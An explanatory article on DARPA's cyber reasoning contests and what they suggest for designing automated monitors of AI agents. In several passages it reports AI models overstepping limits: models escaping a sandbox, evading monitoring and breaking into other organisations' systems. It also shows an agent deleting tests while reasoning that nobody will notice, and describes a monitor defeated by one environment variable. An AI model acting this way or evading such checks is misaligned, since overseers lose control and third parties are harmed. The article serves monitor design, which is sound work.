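# What automated cyber reasoning systems reveal about machine monitoring of AI agents

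## Cyber reasoning systems, intrusion detectors and agent monitors

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves and repairs flaws in other software without human help. The concept comes from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2014 to 2016. According to *CGC*, DARPA's summary of the programme, the aim was to create systems that could reason about flaws, write patches and deploy them on a network in real time. DARPA ran a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025, and the systems in both finals ran without human intervention. The second contest moved the task to real open-source software and gave the teams large language models.

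These contests are relevant to the newer problem of supervising AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. Companies now let agents work on company computers and supervise them with agent monitors, which are automated systems that read what an agent does and flag, block or allow it. Agent monitors have a short track record. Cyber reasoning systems have a somewhat longer one, and intrusion detectors, which watch networks and computers for attacks, have been used for several decades. How much of that experience applies to agent monitors depends on what each kind of system does.

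### From a flaw to a patch

One of the first sample programs that competitors received in the Cyber Grand Challenge was a palindrome checker, according to Lunge Technology's *Overview of released samples*. A user sends it a word and it answers whether the word reads the same backwards. Lunge Technology's *Qualifying Event Style Sample Challenge* reports that a military cadet wrote it as his first C program and made one simple mistake. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the user's input but reads up to 128 bytes at a time.

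A word longer than the reserved space runs past the end and overwrites whatever the program has stored next to it, which can include the address where the program should continue after it finishes reading. The program then jumps to a meaningless address and crashes. If an attacker chose the extra bytes carefully, the program may instead jump to an address the attacker picked.

A cyber reasoning system is given the program but no information about where the flaw is. It might find this one by fuzzing, or running the program on many machine-generated inputs and recording which ones crash it. Suppose a string of 120 letters crashes the checker every time. That string is a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it. The system then writes a patch, in this case a small change that stops the program from reading more than 64 bytes, and outputs both the proof and the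 patch.

A machine can check both the proof and the fix by running them. The 120 letters should crash the old version but not the new one, and the new version should still recognise palindromes. Without that last condition the task would be trivial, since a program that ignores all input is perfectly secure. LegitBS's *Building a Challenge Binary*, a guide for people who wrote programs for the contest, requires the same of their reference fixes. The flawed and repaired versions must both pass every functional test, and the proof must crash only the flawed one.

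The contests set harder versions of this exercise. In the 2016 final, a proof had to force agreed values into two of the processor's registers, one of them the pointer to the next instruction, or read four bytes from an agreed range of memory; a crash alone did not count (Lunge Technology, *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*). For the 2025 contest, *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) isolates the repair half of the task. The patching system receives the program's full source code, a working proof of vulnerability, the code that feeds inputs to the program and a set of functional tests, and must change the source code to stop the crash. A complete system must also find the proof. It can start from a whole source tree, a single recent change, a collection of sample inputs or a report from another tool (Chin, Kim and colleagues, *OSS-CRS*, 2026).

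Passing the tests is strong evidence that a patch is correct, but a patch that passes can still be wrong. For this reason, when Zhang, Park and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) tried two AI patching agents on the flaws from the 2025 final, they had two reviewers read the patches that passed the automatic checks.

### Watching instead of repairing

An intrusion detector reads network traffic or computer logs and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. It could protect the palindrome checker without access to the checker's code, by reading incoming messages and perhaps flagging any longer than 64 bytes. That rule would catch the attack, but it would also flag a user who pastes in a harmless long sentence. Such an alert shows only that a message resembles an attack, whereas a proof of vulnerability causes a crash that anyone can reproduce.

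Some of these systems only report incidents, while others also intervene. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (NIST, 2007), published by the US standards agency, treats the two together as systems that identify and stop potentially harmful incidents. Official guidance has changed little since. NIST released a draft revision in 2012 but never finalised it and eventually retired it.

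An agent monitor also watches behaviour, so it is more like an intrusion detector than a cyber reasoning system. Unlike an intrusion detector, though, it may be able to read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, as well as its commands and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Suppose an agent whose task is to speed up a set of software tests deletes three of them. The tests may have been obsolete. But if the agent has just written that the three would fail and that nobody will notice they are gone, the monitor has much better evidence of why it deleted them, provided that the written reasoning reflects what actually drives the behaviour.

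The two DARPA contests tested repair far more than monitoring. In the 2016 final, each team did receive a copy of the network traffic to its programs and could install filters to block suspicious messages. The organisers mixed rival teams' attacks with up to 1,050 ordinary test interactions per round, so in principle the systems had to perform intrusion detection. But *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), which describes the third-placed system, reports that all but two teams left the filter unused because they could not predict how much it would slow their programs down. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* reports that the second-placed system mined the traffic for sample inputs that would help it find more bugs.

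The 2025 final had no live traffic to watch. The nearest equivalent was a side task in which systems judged whether alerts from static analysers, tools that flag suspicious code without running it, were valid. The organisers sent out 13 alerts, of which eight were valid. A correct verdict earned at most one point, while a patch earned up to six. In the scores that Zhang and colleagues tabulate, verdicts alone account for about 3 per cent of the finalists' points. Evidence on false alarms, tired reviewers and attackers who adapt therefore has to come mainly from intrusion detection.

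### Counting a detector's errors

Four quantities describe how well a watching system performs. The table shows an invented detector that examines 1,000 events, ten of them harmful.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless events | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all events examined that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. The detection rate is the share of harmful events that raise an alert, here 9 out of 10, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert, here 99 out of 990, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a harmful event, here 9 out of 108, or about 8 per cent.

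People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. Here the false-positive rate is 10 per cent, but over 90 per cent of alerts are false because harmless events far outnumber attacks. The detection rate and the false-positive rate describe how the detector handles each kind of event, while the base rate depends on where it is installed. Precision depends on all three. If the same detector is moved to a place where attacks are rarer, a larger share of its alerts will be false, even if it handles each kind of event as before.

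Overall accuracy is a poor guide in such conditions. The detector in the table classifies 900 of the 1,000 events correctly, while a detector that never raised an alert would classify 990 correctly.

A monitor's figures also depend on what counts as an event. An agent monitor can score each command separately or each finished task as a whole. If an agent runs 200 commands during a task and one is harmful, scoring by command gives one harmful event out of 200, while scoring by task gives one out of one. Two monitors' figures are comparable only if their designers counted the same kind of event.

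### What the designers have to decide

Designers first decide what the system will observe. A cyber reasoning system works on code, an intrusion detector on traffic or logs, and an agent monitor on the record of an agent's work. Even a detector with a high detection rate can't catch events that never reach it, and the reason they don't reach it can be mundane. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the AI company Anthropic's internal agent monitoring. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read from the system around them, caused the company's software to misclassify the traffic of internal agents, which made the monitor much less likely to examine it.

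For a cyber reasoning system, a reproducible crash is largely enough to justify an alert. Intrusion detectors and agent monitors more often compute a suspicion score and compare it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful events but also flags more harmless ones. A check that runs before an action takes effect can prevent harm, but it also delays all the harmless work. A check that runs afterwards causes less delay but may come too late. WorkOS, a company that sells access-control software, points out that an agent can complete an irreversible series of steps in the time a human reviewer takes to open the alert.

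Cyber reasoning systems probably differ most from intrusion detectors and agent monitors in how their alerts are checked. They can rerun the proof of vulnerability repeatedly at machine speed. Alerts from intrusion detectors usually go to a security operations centre, the team that receives an organisation's alerts and decides which to investigate. Alerts from agent monitors may go to a person or to another AI model. An experiment cannot always settle whether either of these kinds of alert is correct. For example, whether deleting a folder was tidying or sabotage depends on what the operator (the person or organisation the agent works for) wanted done, which is not recorded in any test script.

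The last decision is how the system responds to an alert. It might install a patch, drop a connection, halt an agent, call a person or just write a line in a log. The harm each response does when the alert is wrong determines how many false alerts are tolerable. With the detector in the table, logging the 99 false alerts causes almost no disruption, but halting an agent at every alert would stop the work at one harmless action in ten.

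### The agent as an insider

Much of network defence relies on the fact that an outside attacker has to break in, which tends to leave traces. ISACA's *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat*, from an association of IT auditors and security staff, observes that traditional security tools mostly look for known bad behaviour crossing a perimeter, while an insider with legitimate access can do harm through what looks like normal business. An AI agent is in the insider's position from the start, because it holds passwords and permissions that its operator gave it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why AI Is Becoming the Enterprise’s Most Dangerous Insider* draws the same parallel and adds the case of a hijacked agent, which acts for an attacker under the operator's credentials.

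Nearly everything an agent does is work that somebody wants, so the base rate of harmful actions is likely to be very low, and the harmful ones consist of the same kinds of commands as the rest. Mistakes also have different consequences than they do in intrusion detection. A defender who can recognise an outside attacker's traffic can discard all of it without losing anything useful, but an operator who blocked everything an agent did would have no reason to run it.

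The comparison between AI agents and human insiders comes largely from the trade press, and it has limits. Insider-threat programmes look for people with a reason to do harm, such as debts, a grudge or a recent resignation. As WorkOS notes, an agent has none of these to detect. The danger comes from the goal it was given, whose intended limits it may not know. But an operator can record every command an agent runs, and sometimes its reasoning, which is more than most employers can learn about their staff.

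An agent can be an insider and an outside attacker at once. Charnock and colleagues report that in July 2026, models under internal testing at OpenAI exploited a flaw in their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had to detect misconduct by an agent with legitimate access to a test environment, while Hugging Face had to detect an intrusion from outside, which is what intrusion detectors are built for. Anthropic later disclosed three incidents, which it had at first failed to notice, in which models being evaluated for hacking ability gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems through misconfigured test environments. A monitor that flagged attack commands would have flagged the assigned work as well as the break-ins, since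 the main difference between them was whose computers the commands reached.

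## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and the cost of automatic defence

The final of the Cyber Grand Challenge took place on 4 August 2016 in the ballroom of a Las Vegas hotel. Seven cyber reasoning systems competed for just over nine hours, and their builders could only watch once the game started. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the archive of the event, lists 96 rounds. Other accounts give 95, probably because the organisers numbered the first round zero.

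The rules came from capture the flag, a game in which teams of hackers defend identical copies of the same software while attacking each other's. Over the day the organisers released 82 small network programs, called services, usually with 15 in play at once. Each system received them as compiled programs without source code. In every round it could send proofs of vulnerability against its six rivals, replace its own services with patched versions or install network filters. It could also download its rivals' patches and look for flaws in them. An air gap cut the machines off from the outside world, and a robotic arm carried discs of game data across it.

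DARPA (2016) awarded the first prize of $2 million to Mayhem, a system built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. Xandra, from a team called TECHx, won $1 million for second place. Mechanical Phish won $750,000 for third place. About a dozen people from a security lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had built it in roughly three months under the team name Shellphish.

### What a round was worth

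The scoring rule explains most of what happened next. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe how the organisers designed it. For every service in every round, a system earned:

100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability runs from 0 to 1 and is the lower of two marks, one for passing functional tests and one for performance. The performance mark depends on the worst of extra processor time, extra elapsed time, extra memory and a quarter of the extra file size. The first 5 per cent of overhead carries no penalty. Security is 1 if any rival proves a vulnerability in the service during the round and 2 otherwise. Evaluation starts at 1 and rises by a sixth for each rival the system defeats with its own proof of a vulnerability, up to 2.

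When a team replaced a service, its availability fell to zero for one round, so the team earned no points for that service, and rivals had a chance to study the new version. The organisers wanted to imitate real companies, where downtime is expensive, and to discourage teams from constantly replacing services as a defence.

Suppose the palindrome checker is in play for ten rounds, the minimum the rules guaranteed. A system that leaves it unpatched scores 200 points a round, or 2,000 in total, if nobody attacks it successfully. If a rival attacks it successfully in every round from the fourth onwards, the total falls to 1,300. A system that gives up its third-round points to install a perfect patch scores 1,800 whether or not the attack comes. The patch gains 500 points if the attack comes and loses 200 if it doesn't, so it raises the expected score only if the chance of attack is above about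 29 per cent.

Real patches slow programs down. If this patch reduces availability to 0.95, the total drops to 1,730, and the patch is worthwhile only if the chance of attack exceeds 39 per cent. This threshold is lower the longer the service will stay in play under attack.

A successful attack increases the number of points a system loses by patching. A system whose proof works against two of its six rivals has an evaluation score of 1.33 and earns about 267 points in an otherwise perfect round. If it patches in that round, it loses all of them, including those from its own attack.

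### The system that did nothing

A later reanalysis used DARPA's published score files to calculate how a system would have done if it had never patched or attacked anything. For each service in each round, it would have received 200 points, or 100 if any team's proof had succeeded against another team's copy of that service. Its total would have been 258,500 points, enough for third place.

| System | Team | Points |
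|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| Imaginary system that does nothing | | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 |

The reanalysis came with two caveats. It assumed that the organisers had scored each round correctly, because a full audit of the scores had not been possible. Some proofs may also have failed against every rival because all of them had already patched. Those proofs would not show up in the scores but would have worked against a system that never patched, so 258,500 may be too high.

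Team Shellphish got 255,678 from a similar calculation that counted a service as exploited in every round after the first successful exploit against any team. They also considered the second caveat but thought it minor, because ForAllSecure had patched only ten programs and so was vulnerable to most working proofs.

The exact placing is uncertain because 258,500 differs from the real third-place score by only 1.6 per cent, and the measurements were about that noisy. Team Shellphish averaged the availability scores for the first round of each service, before anyone could have patched it, and the results ranged from 0.982 for their own system to 0.9985 for the luckiest team. The imaginary system scored a perfect 1. With Shellphish's 0.982 instead, it would still have finished ahead of the real fourth place, so at least four of the seven finalists would have done better by staying idle.

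### Why most patches lost points

Every service contained at least one deliberate flaw, but Price and colleagues report that competitors proved only 20 of the 82 vulnerable during the final. For the other 62, there was no successful attack for a patch to prevent, and patching lost a system a round of points. The base rate was therefore about 24 per cent per service, but several systems behaved as though it were much higher.

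Downtime explains only part of the losses. The average service was in play for about 17 rounds, and the published scores imply successful attacks in 259 of the 1,422 combinations of service and round. A system that did nothing would therefore have lost 25,900 points to attackers. A system that gave each of the 82 services one flawless patch would have lost about 16,400 points to downtime but might have saved most of those 25,900, so patching everything could have come out slightly ahead.

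Before the final, Shellphish tested its patching on the programs from the qualifying round and found that under 2 per cent of patches broke the program or slowed it too much. The team therefore dropped further testing. In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it down. A timing bug also made it submit different patches for the same service in successive rounds, and each submission caused another round of downtime. The team estimated that it lost around 17,000 points to downtime alone, more than the 15,590 points that separated it from first place.

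### Four rules for when to patch

In the months before the final, Shellphish considered four rules for when to patch. The simplest were never to patch and always to patch. A third was to patch a service as soon as an attack on it succeeded. The fourth was to patch a service only after Mechanical Phish had attacked it, on the assumption that rivals could copy the exploit from the network traffic.

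The team chose to patch everything. They expected rivals to exploit about 70 per cent of the services, because systems had crashed roughly that share of programs in the qualifying round and it matched the team's own success rate on DARPA's samples. But the final required working exploits, which are much harder to produce than the crashes that were enough in qualifying. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in over 40 programs during the final but turned only 15 into exploits. The team had settled on patching everything only a few hours before the start, encouraged by how well the patches seemed to work (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018, *Mechanical Phish*).

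Afterwards the team recalculated its score under the other rules.

| Rule | What the system needs to know | Points for Mechanical Phish |
|---|---|---|
| Always patch | Nothing about attacks | 254,452 (actual) |
| Never patch | Nothing about attacks | 267,065 |
| Patch after attacking | Whether its own exploit is ready | 271,506 |
| Patch when exploited | Whether a rival's attack has just succeeded | Not calculated |

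Never patching would have moved Mechanical Phish up to second place, and patching after attacking would have won the contest. (The 2018 article calls this last rule "patch-if-exploited", but it means exploited by Mechanical Phish, not by a rival.)

Team Shellphish call patching when exploited the optimal strategy. It takes a program down for a round only when there is a real attack to stop, but it requires a way to detect exploits, which the team could not build. The organisers told each system when one of its programs had crashed, but often a rival's input had crashed the program without exploiting it. An exploit that reads secret data out of memory, meanwhile, need not crash anything. Replaying the incoming traffic against a private copy of the program might have identified the real exploits, but the services behaved in complicated ways and a replay did not reliably reproduce what had happened.

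Patching a program only after exploiting it replaces a detector with a prediction. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain that the finalists probably had similar abilities, so if one system could find an exploit, others would soon find it too. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 services, so this rule would have limited its patches to at most 15 programs, all demonstrably exploitable. Those 15 made up three-quarters of the services that any finalist exploited.

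Mayhem's builders relied on a similar guess. Alex Rebert, who led the team, told Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that the ideal would have been to see one round into the future. Instead, Mayhem used signs that an attack was likely, such as how quickly it had found a bug itself. If it found one within seconds, rivals presumably would too. Brumley (2018) writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that a patch with 5 per cent overhead could be too risky to install unless someone seemed to be attacking. In ForAllSecure's *The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge With David Brumley* (2019), he attributes part of the win to sometimes leaving a known flaw unpatched.

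Some rivals may have come closer to real detection. Price and colleagues describe an unnamed team that generally replaced a service only after signs that someone had compromised it. Team Shellphish suspected that Xandra did something similar, because opponents compromised 14 of Xandra's services and only 12 of Mechanical Phish's, yet Xandra's were compromised for fewer rounds in total (61 against 68). This pattern suggests detection, but better patches would also produce it.

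A more elaborate approach did no better than the simple rule. In *How Shall We Play a Game?*, Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017) built a game-theoretic model that weighs the chance that an opponent knows about a flaw against the points lost by fixing it. They estimated the chances from the first 15 rounds of the final, then let the model choose Mechanical Phish's moves. Its score rose to 268,543, enough for second place. The loss from a patch could be measured only after the patch was installed, so the model started with a loss of zero. It could then compare the measured loss with the expected loss from attacks and withdraw patches that weren't worth keeping.

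All of these recalculations keep the other six systems' behaviour fixed, although those systems might have reacted if Mechanical Phish had behaved differently. They also rely on hindsight, as the Shellphish team admits. Nobody knew beforehand how many services would be exploited, and if the share had been 70 per cent, patching everything might well have been right.

### Filters that nobody dared to use

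The organisers were surprised that so few teams used the network filters. According to Price and colleagues, the organisers had expected teams to move heavy computation into the filters to get around the limits on patches. They therefore included elapsed time in the performance score, which became the main reason to avoid filters.

Elapsed time was hard to measure. Many services finished so quickly that a small delay in the network or the operating system made a large percentage difference. The organisers obtained repeatable results only after moving all their infrastructure to a different operating system and tuning it carefully. Competitors had even less information, because they could access the real scoring system only during practice sessions of around 30 minutes at unannounced times. Changing a filter also caused a round of downtime, just as a patch did, and Team Shellphish found that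 one service's filter could slow down other services.

The few filters that did run were very simple. They cut off any connection whose contents looked like a reference to the area of memory that held the secret data. Nobody tried a better filter, so we don't know whether one would have been worth the slowdown. The contest is better evidence of how an uncertain penalty for slowing things down can discourage people from trying to detect attacks in traffic than of how well machines can detect them.

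### Good patches withdrawn by mistake

Mechanical Phish monitored the availability scores of its patched services. If a score fell below a threshold, the system restored the original program and never patched that service again. This is a sensible safeguard against bad patches, provided the patch caused the drop.

In round 39, Mechanical Phish patched one more service. Team Shellphish report that over the next two rounds, the performance of every other service it had patched dropped sharply, although those patches had not changed. The services shared a machine, and one of them was apparently slowing the rest. Mechanical Phish had only a separate score for each service, so it treated each drop as evidence against that service's own patch. It withdrew all of those patches, lost points for the downtime, and went back to running the flawed originals.

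According to the published scores, Mechanical Phish earned 2,792 points in round 39, then 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 in the next three rounds. Doing nothing would have earned 2,900 in each of those three rounds, almost 4,900 points more in total. That shortfall is larger than the gap between Mechanical Phish and the hypothetical idle system over the whole contest.

Two other teams told Shellphish they had suffered the same kind of interference. Price and colleagues also describe a system that withdrew services with perfect availability because an unrelated service was using too much processor time. They report the opposite failure too, in which a system kept patches that had reduced a service's availability to zero, round after round, because its builders had made a last-minute decision to remove the code that responded to poor availability.

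### Decoys and cover traffic

The rules set no penalty for a failed attack, and a system could send up to ten proofs per round against each rival service. Some systems used the spare attempts as decoys. Mayhem's builders told Vamosi that when the system had no exploit for a service, it sent a fake one to give rivals more traffic to sort through and make the real attacks harder to pick out. They also sent inputs that crashed a program but could not be turned into exploits. They hoped that some rival would patch automatically after any crash and lose a round unnecessarily.

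Another team's system used random guesses at the secret data as filler attacks, and one guess was correct. At least twice, however, the system replaced a working exploit with a random guess and stopped scoring.

Other tricks targeted the machines that studied patches. One team added an obvious, easily exploited flaw to most of its patched programs, but made it reachable only in the environments people normally use for analysis, not on the contest's own hardware. Price and colleagues report that several opponents were fooled into directing their attacks at this flaw, and they consider the trick an effective defence.

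Mechanical Phish's patches included code that froze a popular emulator, a program that imitates a computer's hardware and that many analysis tools depend on. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues note that the code also froze the organisers' visualisation system while it was displaying an attack on one of the patched programs. Several teams also hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied them, but no rival did.

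These tricks weakened a central idea of the contest. The organisers had made all patches public so that rivals could search them for mistakes. But Shellphish did not dare run its heavier analysis on other teams' patches and knew of no team that did. ForAllSecure had planned to use its patches to take over any machine that analysed them, until a rules clarification forbade it. The company had assumed that rivals' patches would be dangerous, so it never designed Mayhem to examine them. Price and colleagues found no case of a system exploiting a flaw that another team's patch had accidentally introduced.

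It's hard to say how much the noise achieved, because no one measured how many useless patches the fake crashes provoked or how many real attacks went unnoticed among the fakes. There is better evidence that the decoy flaw worked, since the attacks wasted on it are on record. Unlike an ordinary intruder's tricks against a detector, all of these targeted automatic systems whose builders could not step in and change the rules once they saw what was happening.

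### Mayhem's stall and its last place at DEF CON

Partway through the final, Mayhem stopped submitting patches and proofs. Its builders noticed from the game data that it had sent no network traffic for a round. It was designed to send something every round, even if only a fake attack, so they knew at once that something was wrong. They could not log in, and their only other evidence was the machine's power consumption and temperature. One of them told Vamosi that these suggested it was still working hard.

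Accounts differ on how long the fault disabled Mayhem. Computerworld reported that it did so for most of the final 30 rounds, while Team Shellphish dates Mayhem's last successful attack to round 49. Mayhem's builders gave live interviews about its lead during the day to an audience watching a delayed broadcast.

Mayhem still won, and judging by the round-by-round scores, the stall seems to have done it little harm. It was 11,701 points ahead of where an idle system would have been after the first 30 rounds, and 11,542 points ahead at the end. Over the last two-thirds of the game it therefore scored slightly less than an idle system would have, and in rounds 81 to 91 the two scores were identical. Mayhem won because it started strongly and because its failure happened to leave its services running undisturbed.

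The prize included a place in that week's DEF CON capture-the-flag tournament, whose organisers had adopted the same format so that a machine could play against people. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, predicted that any result better than last would be shocking. Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points against the winners' 113,555. But the team just above it scored only 73,368, and Brumley writes that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

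Shellphish's human players also took part, working alongside Mechanical Phish, and finished tenth. The system used the players' interactions with each program as starting points for its own search. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, this method produced more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found. These results date from 2016 and don't show how today's systems would do against the same opponents.

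### The organisers' explanation

Price and colleagues agree that many of the systems' choices were poor but attribute a good part of them to the scoring. In the qualifying round, the organisers tested every patched program against attacks written by the people who planted the flaws, so a system that returned the original program scored zero. For the final, the organisers dropped these reference attacks, expecting them to stop working once programs had changed, and counted only attacks from competitors. This made doing nothing a reasonable strategy. In retrospect, Price and colleagues think that keeping the reference attacks might have given teams more reason to defend themselves and would have shown the systems' patching better.

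The organisers also regret keeping the details of the performance score secret. They did so to stop teams from gaming it, but some teams misjudged how much a patch would lower their score. The services were so small that one extra page of memory could ruin a score. To reduce this effect, the organisers had padded each program with a useless document and some pointless computation. Teams realised they could delete the padding and use the freed memory and processing time for general-purpose hardening, which the performance limits were supposed to discourage.

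The scoring explains why doing nothing ranked so high, but not why Mechanical Phish had to remove more than a fifth of its patches, or why seven systems together broke only 20 of the 82 programs, all of which had flaws. The reanalysis describes the game as well designed and treats the result as a sign of how incomplete the systems still were. Both explanations are probably right. The scoring penalized action heavily, and the systems were not yet good enough at attacking or patching to earn back the lost points.

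### Blocking and undoing an agent's actions

An agent monitor that can block actions faces much the same trade-off as a system deciding whether to patch, but the relative harms are different. In the contest, a round of downtime lost a team twice as many points as a round under attack, so it wasn't worth guarding against unlikely attacks. An agent that wipes a company's customer records could do more damage than thousands of needless interruptions, so it makes sense to block that action even when harm is improbable.

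The contest gives operators a reason to measure how often harmful actions occur and how often the response itself causes trouble, both under working conditions, before setting a threshold. It doesn't provide a threshold they could copy. Shellphish extrapolated both rates from an easier test, overestimating the rate of harmful actions by a factor of almost three and underestimating the rate of trouble from the response by a factor of more than ten. The rate of harmful actions can also change quickly. Most services survived unpatched in 2016 because the attackers were weak, and a rule tuned to weak attackers would fail against stronger ones.

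Undoing an action instead of blocking it lets a monitor wait to see the effects, but the monitor then has to identify what caused any problem. Suppose a monitor rolls back an agent's latest change whenever a server slows down. If another program on the server is responsible, the monitor will discard good work and the server will stay slow. A simple precaution is to check whether things the agent never touched have also slowed down. Mechanical Phish could always return to the original program, but a monitor cannot undo an email an agent has sent or an invoice it has paid, so it has to decide whether to allow such actions before they happen.

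Outsiders can also try to trigger automatic responses on purpose. Mayhem's builders sent harmless crashes, hoping to provoke patches that would lower their opponents' scores. Similarly, someone who can get text to an agent, for instance through a web page it reads, might be able to trigger a monitor that halts the agent at anything suspicious. No one in the contest showed that this works at scale, but the risk is a reason to limit what a single alert can shut down.

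A monitor can also stall, as Mayhem did. Mayhem's builders caught the problem because silence was abnormal for their system, but a monitor that reports only problems is often silent when it is working. A power reading or a running process is weak evidence that such a monitor still works. An operator could regularly plant a harmless test action that the monitor should flag, and treat a missed one as a failure. The operator also has to decide what the agent may do while the monitor is down. Mayhem's services kept running, which did little harm when successful attacks were rare. For an agent, it would probably be better to let routine work continue and hold irreversible actions until the monitor is working again.

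## The AI Cyber Challenge and the checking of alerts by proof

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, teams earned points only for what they submitted, so an idle system would have scored zero, whereas in 2016 it would have come third. Seven systems worked separately on the same open-source software for about 143 hours, looking for flaws and writing patches. Trail of Bits, the New York company that came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

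Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the organisers' database, describe 53 challenge projects. These came from programs such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers planted flaws in many of the projects. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old bugs, so that the answers would not be in language models' training data. The systems had 12 hours for tasks where a flaw could be anywhere in the program, and six hours for tasks that involved examining a single change to the code. Some tasks contained no planted flaw.

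All seven systems used language models, but to different degrees. Team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and used models for jobs such as writing starting inputs. Theori, whose members included people from the 2016 Mayhem team, describes its design as "LLM-first", with fuzzing and static analysis as backup.

The models seem to have helped. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing on the same software under good laboratory conditions and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing missed. Some of those flaws were reachable only with inputs that random changes rarely produce, such as correctly compressed data or a valid spreadsheet.

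### Two sets of counts

Of the 63 planted flaws, the seven systems together found 54 (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). No single system came close to the combined total. Trail of Bits's system, for example, found 28 and patched 19.

Some reports of the contest give lower percentages. The award ceremony slides by DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), put the number of planted flaws at 70, so the shares found and patched were 77 and 61 per cent. The competition's administrator later reviewed the total and corrected it to 63, but the numbers found and patched stayed the same. DARPA's corrected announcement still says in one place that teams patched 68 per cent of the flaws they identified. The 43 patched flaws are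 68 per cent of all 63 planted flaws, but 80 per cent of the 54 that the systems found.

Zhang and colleagues also use 63, but they count 48 scored projects, while DARPA counts 53. The other five lacked harnesses, the small programs that feed test inputs into a larger program, so the organisers left them out of the scoring.

The counts of real flaws, which nobody had planted, are harder to reconcile. DARPA reported 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues report 25, with patches for 12. Neither explains the difference. DARPA published its figure on the day of the awards, when the software's maintainers were still receiving the reports, so the later count may include findings that took longer to assess.

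### What a wrong submission cost

The organisers set points according to how much developer time each submission would save. A patch was worth up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two. A system could also earn up to seven points by correctly linking its findings about the same flaw, or lose up to seven by linking them wrongly. Points for everything except these links fell over time, to half their starting value at the deadline.

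To discourage guessing, the organisers then reduced each system's total on each task according to its accuracy, the share of its submissions that were correct. At 90 per cent accuracy the reduction was negligible. At 50 per cent it was 6 per cent, and at 40 per cent it was 13 per cent. These figures fit a simple formula, in which *r* is the accuracy and the system keeps this fraction of its points:

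1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Because the error rate is raised to the fourth power, occasional mistakes barely reduce a system's score, but the penalty rises quickly once most submissions are wrong. A system with 20 per cent accuracy would lose 41 per cent of its points.

| Team | Final points | Points lost to inaccuracy | Correct patches | Patch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | 31 of 37 | 84% |
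| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | 19 of 24 | 79% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | 20 of 63 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | 11 of 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | 1 of 3 | 33% |

Before the reduction, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, which left Theori in third place, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. The prize was $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third.

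Theori's strategy was riskier than its rival's. According to *AIxCC finals*, a guide to the finalists that Trail of Bits wrote before the results and called its best guess, Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for every patch backed by a proof. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta never submitted a patch without a proof. But speculation may not have been the main problem. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori's wrong patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, and suspect that parallel processes were producing patches without enough checking for duplicates. Patching without a proof also worked sometimes. Carney's slides list three such patches among the 11 for real flaws.

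The score reduction for inaccuracy decided second place, but it was small compared with the number of mistakes. Theori and Trail of Bits earned almost the same number of points for patches, 101.6 and 100.9, but Theori submitted 43 wrong patches and Trail of Bits submitted five. A developer who received Theori's patches would have had to reject two out of every three, yet the contest deducted only about 7 per cent of Theori's score. The organisers could be lenient because they were not maintaining the software. An operator choosing an agent monitor would probably want to penalise false alerts more heavily, especially if a person has to read each one.

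### Thirteen reports

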